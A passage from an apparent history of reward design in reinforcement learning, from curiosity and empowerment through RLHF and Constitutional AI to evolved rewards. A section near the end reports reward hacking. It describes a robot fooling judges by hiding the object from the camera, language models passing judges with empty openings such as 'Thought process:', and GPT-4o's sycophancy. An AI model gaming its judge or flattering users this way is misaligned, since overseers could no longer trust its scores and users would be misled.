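Schmidhuber soon proposed a remedy, in *Curious model-building control systems*, also from 1991. The agent should receive reward for improvement in its predictions, and not for the errors themselves. If $e_t$ is the average error now and $e_{t-\tau}$ is the average error some time earlier, the reward is

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = e_{t-\tau} - e_t$$

For the two buttons, the term $p(1-p)$ appears in both errors and cancels, leaving $(p-q_{\text{old}})^2 - (p-q_{\text{new}})^2$, which is positive only if the model has learned something.

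The table gives both rewards. The model starts by predicting 0.5 for each button. After each press of A, it moves its prediction for A a tenth of the way towards 1. Its prediction for B stays at 0.5, since no other prediction does better on average. Learning progress here is the fall in error over the last ten presses of the same button.

| Presses of that button | Error, A | Progress, A | Error, B | Progress, B |
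|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | – |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.250 | 0 |

With prediction error as the reward, the agent would soon settle on B. With learning progress as the reward, it would concentrate on A until it had learned what A does, and after that neither button would give any reward.

If the agent measures progress by comparing its latest error with the one before, it can press B, then A, and record a drop from 0.25 to nearly 0 without having learned anything. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner addressed this problem in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). Their algorithm divides situations into regions, keeps a separate predictor for each, and measures progress only within a region. It splits the regions further as the agent gains experience.

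They tried it on a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat, with one toy that it could bite and another that it could swat. At first its movements were unorganised. Later it concentrated for periods on one kind of movement, such as biting, regardless of the object in front of it. Later still it mostly bit the toy it could bite and swatted the one it could swat. No reward was defined in terms of toys. However, the researchers had already programmed turning the head, biting and swatting as ready-made movements with a few adjustable settings, and had given the robot sensors that directly detected whether it had something in its mouth or whether something in front of it was swinging. As with Mataric's puck collectors, this made the learning problem far smaller. It also meant that nearly everything the robot could make progress on involved toys.

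### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different measure in *Empowerment* (2005). It scores a state by how much control the agent has there, whatever it might later want to do. Formally, the empowerment of a state $s$ over $n$ steps is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the later state gives about the agent's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions. If the environment has no randomness, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps.

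For example, an agent on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. In the open it can reach 5 squares in one step, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach 3, which gives about 1.6 bits. If it is walled in on all sides, it can only stay put, so its empowerment is 0. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids dead ends and prefers positions from which it can reach many others.

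Noise that the agent can't influence doesn't increase empowerment. Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the sequences of actions get longer, since 5 actions give nearly 10 million different sequences of 10 steps. The result also depends on what counts as a state. If the grid contains a box that the agent can push, standing next to the box raises empowerment only if the state includes the box's position.

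### Tests in video games

These ideas stayed mostly in small simulations and simple robots until deep learning made it possible to learn from images. For an agent that sees a screen, the error in predicting every pixel is a poor measure of surprise, because most of the changes, such as leaves moving in the wind, don't matter to it. Deepak Pathak, Pulkit Agrawal, Alexei Efros and Trevor Darrell offered a solution in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). They trained one network to infer from two successive frames which action the agent had taken between them. To do that, the network has to represent features of the image that the agent's actions affect, and representing anything else helps little. A second network predicted those features for the next frame, and its error was the agent's reward.

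They tested this in a maze built in the game Doom, where the only task reward came from reaching a distant goal. In the hardest version, the goal was about 350 steps away by the best route. A standard learning algorithm failed to reach it, but the same algorithm with the curiosity reward learned to do so. In another test, they filled 40% of the screen with random noise. The agent with learned features still succeeded, but a version that predicted raw pixels struggled. In Super Mario Bros., with no reward from the game, the agent got more than 30% of the way through the first level.

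In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Pathak and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, since an agent could use it to learn that dying is bad. They then checked the game scores, which the agents had never received. With the learned features of 2017, agents scored higher than random play in about 75% of the Atari games. With features from a random, untrained network, they did so in about 70%, so the choice of features mattered less than one might expect. In Super Mario Bros., an agent found 11 levels. In two-player Pong, where curiosity drove both sides, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

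The same study demonstrated the problem of noise by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting one of the agent's actions change the channel to a random picture. The agent learned to find a goal elsewhere in the maze far more slowly when the television was there. The learned features of 2017 can't filter out the channel changes, because the agent's own action causes them. This is the same problem as with button B, with random pictures instead of bells. Researchers have since called it the noisy television problem.

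### Random network distillation

Later in 2018 Burda, Edwards, Amos Storkey and Oleg Klimov proposed a simple way around part of the problem in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They created a network with random weights and never changed it. This target network turns each screen into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. They then trained a second network to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the agent had seen. The reward for a screen $x$ is how badly the second network does:

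$$r^{\text{int}}(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the fixed network and $\hat{f}$ is the trained one. On familiar screens the two agree closely, and on unfamiliar ones they usually don't, so the error measures novelty. The agent no longer has to predict what comes next. For any given screen there is exactly one right answer, so randomness in the environment can't keep the error high once the trained network has learned that kind of screen. A television with an endless supply of truly new pictures could still hold the error up for a long time.

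The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that had become the standard example of a sparse reward. The player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything, and an agent acting at random almost never does this. Burda and colleagues combined the novelty reward with the game's own score. After nearly two billion frames, their agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without the novelty reward and 4,753 for an average human player. But in Pitfall!, another game with sparse rewards, the agent found no positive reward.

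Montezuma's Revenge may have made exploration bonuses look more effective than they are. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019) kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the bonus. In this setting, the newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or on the other Atari games known for hard exploration. In games where exploration was easy, a bonus could do worse than the old method of occasionally choosing a random action. These findings don't refute the result of 8,152, which came from a different algorithm and much more training, but they suggest caution about crediting the bonus alone.

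### Skills without a task reward

Benjamin Eysenbach, Abhishek Gupta, Julian Ibarz and Sergey Levine wanted agents to learn a repertoire of behaviour before anyone gave them a task. Their method, from *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), goes by the initials DIAYN. At the start of each attempt, the program picks a skill number $z$ at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, sees the states that the agent visits and tries to guess the number. The agent's reward is

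$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of having picked it. With 50 equally likely skills, a state that tells the discriminator nothing earns 0. A state that makes it certain earns $\log 50$, or about 3.9. The agent does best when each skill leads to states that the others avoid. Like empowerment, this rewards a link between what the agent chooses and where it ends up.

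In simulation, agents with two or four legs learned to run forwards and backwards, hop and do flips. On some standard benchmarks, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward. A person or a task reward still had to pick that skill out from the rest. States can also differ in ways that nobody cares about, such as the angle of one leg. For a navigation task with a simulated ant, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the position of the ant's body, so that different skills had to go to different places. This helped a great deal, but it relied on the researchers knowing something about the task.

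### Curiosity for language models

These methods now have a use in training language models, because a model trained on problems with checkable answers often settles on a few ways of solving them and stops trying others. *CDE* (Runpeng Dai and colleagues, 2025) added a curiosity bonus to such training. One part of the bonus is the model's perplexity on its own answer, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to it. The other is how much several estimates of the answer's value disagree. The bonus raised scores by about 3 points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

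The noisy-television problem also occurs in text, since a string of random words is always surprising. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the perplexity bonus relative to the reward for correctness. The bonus affects how the model searches, while an answer key still determines which answers are correct.

Loris Gaven, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) also returned to learning progress in *MAGELLAN*. They trained a language model agent to predict how fast it would improve at different goals, and used the predictions to decide what it should practise. Measuring progress separately on every goal would take far too many attempts, so the method relies on similarities between goals. Of the methods tested in their experiment, only this one enabled the agent to master all of a large and changing set of goals. The researchers had built the environment and the space of goals.

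### How autonomous is a curious agent?

Such agents are arguably more autonomous. Burda and colleagues used the same kind of reward in 54 environments, whereas hand-written rewards would have required somebody to work out what mattered in each one. The reward signal therefore takes almost no work per task. The fact that a person wrote the formula isn't a convincing objection, since animals didn't choose to be curious either, and computers can find rewards for exploration by evolutionary search.

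The agent's behavior depends heavily on the formula, though. In the two-button example, an agent rewarded for prediction error presses B forever, while one rewarded for learning progress gives up on B and learns what A does. Nothing in the environment determines which is right. People prefer the second agent because they think understanding things is worthwhile and staring at static isn't. Random network distillation and the features of 2017 are later attempts to bring the formula closer to what people consider interesting. Researchers are still working on the Reward Problem, although they now do so once for many environments.

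The success in video games is also partly due to how games are designed. Burda and colleagues point out that people design games to be interesting, with new scenery and new enemies as a reward for playing well. In Super Mario Bros., an agent sees new things by going right and staying alive, because dying sends it back to a beginning it has already learned to predict. Curiosity and the score therefore reward much the same behaviour. A novelty reward alone would not keep a car safe in this way, because an empty motorway quickly becomes predictable and there are many different ways to crash.

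## Rewards learned from people, and then from models that stand in for them, 2000 to 2026

Driving safely is much easier than writing a reward function for it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) said that they could both drive but couldn't confidently write such a function. A driver trades off speed, distance from the car ahead, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. In practice, engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. People, however, teach teenagers to drive mostly by showing them how.

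### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using it to teach an agent a skill by demonstration and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising.

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero, so all policies are optimal, including the expert's. Watching the expert for longer can never rule out this reward function.

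Several nontrivial reward functions can also explain the same behavior. If a reward function makes the expert's policy optimal, doubling the function keeps that policy optimal, and so does adding any potential-based bonus, by the shaping theorem. A driver who stays in the right lane may like that lane, dislike the others or be about to take an exit.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the expert's policy from worse ones. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies do equally well. It's a sensible way to break ties, but the chosen function may not be the one the expert had in mind.

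### Matching an expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng found a way to avoid the problem. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features,

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists facts about the state, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has hit something, and $w$ contains the unknown weights. The average return of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(S_t)\right]$$

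The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the discounted total of each feature. An agent with the same totals as the expert also has the same return, whatever the weights are. The agent therefore doesn't need to know whether the expert stays right because they like the right lane or because they want to avoid the left one. If the totals nearly match and the weights aren't too large, the returns nearly match too.

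Their algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, then trains a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights. It repeats these two steps until no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny advantage. Some mixture of the policies it has found will then do almost as well as the expert. A person can instead look through the policies and pick one.

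One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles on a simulated highway, for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection. The table shows three of the styles, with each feature total given as a rough share of time.

| Style demonstrated | In collision: expert, agent | In right lane: expert, agent | Learned weight on collisions |
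|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0%, 0.01% | 59.8%, 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7%, 13.3% | 47.0%, 57.6% | +0.234 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0%, 5.4% | 0%, 0% | +0.009 |

The third driver hit cars fairly often, but only because they were in the way, and the learned weight on collisions is close to zero. The theory guarantees only that the agent will perform about as well as the expert, not that the learned weights will be this sensible.

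The researchers chose the features, which covered the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. If no feature covers pedestrians, the agent can't learn that the driver avoids them, however many demonstrations it sees. Choosing features still takes less work than setting all the weights, and sometimes the demonstrations already exist. Other researchers learned drivers' route preferences from over 100,000 miles of GPS data from Pittsburgh taxis, using features such as road type and number of lanes.

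### A trainer with two keys

Demonstration requires somebody who can do the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that many robots have too many moving parts for a person to control, and that flying a helicopter takes an expert even in simulation. But people can often judge how well a task is done even when they can't do it themselves. In Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, a trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval.

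TAMER is close to Turing's 1948 proposal, in which a teacher sends signals of pleasure and pain. But a TAMER agent also learns a model that predicts how the trainer would respond to each available action, and it picks the action with the best predicted response. The agent can therefore keep using the trainer's judgement after the trainer stops pressing keys, and in situations the trainer has never seen. The model of the trainer is an early reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would judge behaviour.

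Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer already takes later consequences into account, so the agent doesn't add up the predicted signals over time the way ordinary reinforcement learning does. A trainer who sees a Tetris piece leave an awkward hole, for example, can disapprove immediately. Matching feedback to the right action is harder in faster tasks. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

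Nine people, at least a quarter of whom couldn't program, trained Tetris agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. A standard learning algorithm that Knox and Stone tried cleared about 30 lines after hundreds of games.

However, slower automatic methods eventually did far better. One genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Tetris has an obvious score, so a human trainer mainly helps the agent start quickly. Human judgement is more valuable for tasks where nobody knows how to define a score.

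### Learning from comparisons

A deep reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of play, which is more than a person can watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people about less than 1% of the agent's experience. They showed a person two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

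Three processes run at the same time. The agent learns to maximise the reward that a reward model predicts. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person. It also fits the reward model to all the person's answers so far.

To learn from the answers, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Let $\hat{R}_1$ and $\hat{R}_2$ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The probability that the person prefers the first is

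$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}_1}}{e^{\hat{R}_1} + e^{\hat{R}_2}}$$

If the predicted rewards are 2 and 1, this gives $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

The training error for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the error is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer changes the model more. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the first clip's probability from 73% to about 71%.

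Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons show only the differences between rewards, not their absolute levels. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the rewards to have an average of zero.

Their best-known experiment taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It took 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves, and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a hand-written reward for the backflip, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum that included the robot's height. That reward took two hours to write and produced a much less elegant backflip.

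The researchers also tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then made most comparisons in 3 to 5 seconds. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

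In a few cases, agents learned better from human judgement than from the official reward. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it has little to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, which in effect shaped the reward.

People had to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it changed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of what mattered. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned from clips of the agent early in training and was rating behaviour unlike anything in those clips.

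People also make mistakes that an agent can exploit. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This was reward hacking that exploited the judges' trouble seeing depth rather than a badly written formula. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

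### Forty contractors and a language model

A reward function for a backflip would be awkward to write, and one for good answers to arbitrary requests, such as a request for a short story about a frog, would be close to impossible. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next word of internet text, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

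They trained the models in three stages.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between 4 and 9 of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking 9 answers gives 36 comparisons at once. A reward model learned from these in the same way as with the video clips.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the scores that the reward model gave to its answers. No person judged the answers at this stage.

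The third stage also needed something to stop the language model from drifting into strange text that happened to score well. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model from the first stage. With $\beta = 0.02$, an answer that is a thousand times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\pi_0$ loses about 0.14 in reward. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but doesn't improve it.

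Judges preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When a task required answers based only on a given text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text about half as often as GPT-3.

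The judges were about 40 contractors from the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers chose them partly for how closely their rankings and their labels of sensitive text matched the researchers' own. Nineteen answered a survey about themselves, and three quarters of those were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

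Two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time, and to save money, most comparisons were each given to only one contractor. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the judgments of four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the judgments of the rest. The models were 70% accurate for the new contractors, compared with 72% for those they were trained on, so they had learned more than the quirks of individual contractors, though all the contractors had passed the same screening.

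The researchers also shaped the contractors' judgements by writing the instructions and answering questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions with fairly clear answers, partly because they had asked for answers that admit uncertainty.

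Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the model to a particular group of people, not to human values in general. The group included the contractors, the researchers and the OpenAI customers whose prompts made up most of the data, but left out most of the people language models would affect.

### A model in the judge's place

Human rankings are slow and expensive to collect, and changing the objective means collecting new ones. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) replaced part of this work, the human labeling of which answers were harmful, with a short list of written principles called a constitution.

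In the first phase, a language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in light of a principle and rewrites it, and is then trained to produce the rewritten version directly. In the second phase, a model reads two answers along with a principle from the list and picks the better one. These choices replace the contractors' rankings, though people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The rest works much as it did for InstructGPT.

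The designers can change what counts as harmful by editing a sentence and running the process again. The rules are also open to inspection. Bai and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid choosing some principles, even if those principles stay hidden or implicit.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports early findings that feedback from models works about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and costs much less. It also argues that the principles in a constitution are specific enough to carry some of the designers' preferences, whereas the principles behind human rankings are usually much less specific. The difference seems smaller for InstructGPT, whose contractors had detailed instructions for weighing helpfulness against harm. With those instructions, as with a constitution, a small group wrote down what the judges should look for. In a variation called Inverse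 Constitutional AI, a model extracts the principles from human judgements.

Each principle in a constitution has to be fairly broad, because it must cover most of what people want from an answer. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) instead trains a separate preference model for each of several narrower principles. This makes it easier to see why an answer scored badly, but somebody has to decide how to combine the scores.

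In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues used one model both to write answers and to judge them. The model produced several answers to each new prompt and gave each a mark out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and training made the model more likely to write the better one. The improved model then repeated the process, again judging its own answers.

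Over two rounds of this, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test rose from about 10% to about 20%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and the test used a language model as the judge. People had written the marking scheme and a few thousand starting examples. Some later methods use no marking scheme and instead reward a model when its answers are consistent with each other.

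With all these methods, people supplied demonstrations, comparisons or written principles, and a model turned these into a reward, so designers no longer had to code one for each task. This saved about an hour for a single backflip. It saved far more for InstructGPT, because one reward model could score stories, summaries and answers to questions, including answers to thousands of prompts that no contractor had ranked. Human effort per task fell almost to nothing, although the work still occupied 40 people in total. A written constitution also reduces the total effort.

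### What happens when a model trains against its judge

A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still make a poor reward. Suppose it is right 99% of the time, but always gives top marks to answers that contain a certain phrase. The phrase may hardly ever appear in a test on ordinary answers, so the flaw barely lowers the judge's measured accuracy. A model trained against this judge can learn to use the phrase every time.

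Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a general version of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As a language model trained against one of the smaller models, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell. Making the smaller models bigger and training them on more data reduced this divergence but did not prevent it.

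*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, reports a much cruder failure in language models that check an answer against a known correct one. These judges often accepted responses that contained no answer, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:", even though checking against a known answer ought to be easier than judging quality. The researchers came across the problem when a training run collapsed because the model had learned to produce only short openings like these. They trained a more robust judge by adding examples of empty openings marked as wrong, but a model in training may find tricks that those examples don't cover.

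Training on human approval can go wrong in a similar way on a large scale. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automatic evaluations and the trials with users looked good.

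## Rewards found by search, 1991 to 2026

Learning a reward from people requires someone to give demonstrations, make comparisons or write down principles. Animals got their rewards without this help. Evolution produced the internal reward system that makes food pleasant and injury painful, and the only feedback was how many offspring each animal left. Researchers have copied this with two nested processes, in which an outer search chooses a reward function and an agent learns from it over its lifetime.

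### Inherited goals

In 1991, Ackley and Littman, two researchers at the American telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was the only feedback. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes their simulation of a population in an artificial world. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The action network chose what to do, and the agent adjusted it by learning. The evaluation network scored the agent's situation and stayed fixed throughout the agent's life. When the score rose, the agent became more likely to repeat what it had just done.

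The agents received no outside signal of what was good for them, so an agent with a bad evaluation network learned to seek out harmful things and tended to die before reproducing. Populations that combined learning with evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two.

Singh and colleagues had reservations about this work because what evolved was closer to a value function than to a primary reward, and because there was no theory of what makes a reward function good. They proposed such a theory in 2009.

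### The optimal reward

They start with a fitness function, the outer measure by which a reward function is itself judged. A longer account followed a year later from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, which defines the optimal reward function as

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle} \left[ F(h) \right]$$

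In each lifetime, the agent $A$ learns in an environment $E$ drawn from the distribution $P$, with a candidate $r$ from the set $\mathcal{R}$ as its reward function. The history $h$ records everything that happens in that lifetime, and the fitness function $F$ turns $h$ into a score. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score over many lifetimes.

The agent maximises $r$, not $F$. A designer could reward the agent whenever its fitness goes up, and $\mathcal{R}$ includes that reward, so the optimal reward can't do worse by definition. Whether another reward does better depends on the agent and the environments.

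### Hungry and thirsty

Singh and colleagues tested this on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. One corner has food and another has water. These corners change between lifetimes but not within one. Eating stops the agent being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat when it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step.

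The agent learned by Q-learning for 75,000 steps. The candidate reward functions could depend only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each one consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers tried 3,240 combinations. This one won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agent is nearly always hungry. It includes a 0.04 penalty for thirst, even though thirst doesn't appear in the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best one based purely on fitness also penalised thirst.

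The penalty helps because the agent's reward improves as soon as it drinks. If only eating is rewarded, the benefit of drinking comes late and often doesn't come at all. Food and water are at least five moves apart, so an agent that drinks and sets off for the food has at most a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of arriving before it is thirsty again. Q-learning would learn that drinking leads to reward given enough time, but the agent has only one lifetime.

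The size of the penalty also matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, the relief from one drink is worth about 0.37 on average, a little less than the reward for one meal. If the penalty were ten times larger, a drink would be worth about seven meals. Some candidates kept the agent free of thirst much more often than the winner did, but their agents ate too little.

A reward of zero for everything except eating did very badly. The researchers suspect this was because the agent's initial Q-values were close to zero. A small negative reward makes each action look worse once the agent has tried it, which encourages the agent to try other actions. A reward of zero doesn't have this effect.

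The search therefore found that an agent has to drink before it can eat, which was true in every environment. The agent learned during its own lifetime where the food and water were.

### Practising on empty boxes

In a second experiment, the same grid had two boxes in random corners. A closed box normally contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat, and then the food escaped. Each open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step.

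In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain fitness in the first half of its life. The researchers evaluated 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave an agent 0.3 or 0.5 for having eaten, and gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. An agent with this reward spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes because half-open boxes reduced its penalty. When the food appeared, it had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and it immediately began eating at nearly its full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn after step 10,000 that opening boxes leads to food.

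This looks a lot like play, and it plausibly explains why evolution would make play enjoyable. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Animals find both eating and play rewarding because both contribute to evolutionary success, though eating does so more directly.

I would be tempted to say that curiosity emerged from nothing, but the researchers had done much of the work.

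The researchers let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage play, and they picked the candidate values after experimenting with the same environments. They also tuned how quickly the boxes closed so that running between the two would earn more reward than waiting at one. Choosing among 54,000 candidates amounts to making fewer than 16 yes-or-no decisions, and people had already made the other decisions about the reward.

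### Why the agent's reward should differ from the designer's goal

An agent can do better at a goal by pursuing something else. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that this happens because agents can't plan far enough ahead, remember enough or model their surroundings accurately, and a different reward can compensate for these limits.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until reaching it. It plans thoroughly, but its model leaves out where it has already looked. The table converts their results to worms per 10,000 steps.

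| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Best reward found by search | 745 |
| Remembers where it has looked, rewarded only for eating | 1,153 |

The first agent's model predicts food where the agent has found it before, so the agent gets stuck and does far worse than one with no plan. The best reward gives a small weight to eating and a much larger one to actions that the agent hasn't taken recently in its current position. This keeps the agent moving systematically from corridor to corridor, so its model does much less harm even though it is no better than before.

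Potential-based shaping couldn't have helped this agent. The agent works out the best policy for its model, and the shaping theorem applies to the model as well as to the real environment, so the bonus wouldn't change the plan.

In another version, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, it moved at random whatever its reward. When it could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere, rewarding it only for eating was already optimal. Between these extremes, the reward found by search helped, sometimes at least as much as two extra steps of planning did.

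Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would never benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. If they're right, this kind of search should become less useful as agents improve, because a strong enough agent can learn directly from the designer's measure. But a stronger agent doesn't help the designer choose that measure, and a mistake in it matters more when the agent is better at maximising it.

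### Better ways to search

Trying every candidate takes a huge amount of computation. If the researchers tested each of the 54,000 reward functions for the boxes in 200 environments, as their reported averages suggest, one version of the experiment took about 216 billion simulated steps on a grid of only 36 squares.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs and repeatedly varies the better ones. On the hungry-thirsty problem, genetic programming found a better reward function than the exhaustive search had, partly because it wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. Niekum then added up to four irrelevant variables containing random numbers. These slowed the search only a little, so the designer may not need to know in advance exactly which facts the reward should depend on.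 These were early results on one small problem.

A gradient can make the search even more efficient, because it shows which small change to the reward function would help. Sorg developed a method in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) that improves the reward function while the agent is using it. Zeyu Zheng and colleagues applied a related method to Atari games in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). The learned rewards varied within a game, so they did more than favour certain actions.

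A later paper extended this to whole lifetimes. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, represented the reward function as a neural network with adjustable weights $\eta$. The agent updates its policy weights $\theta$ using this reward, and the program then adjusts $\eta$ in the direction

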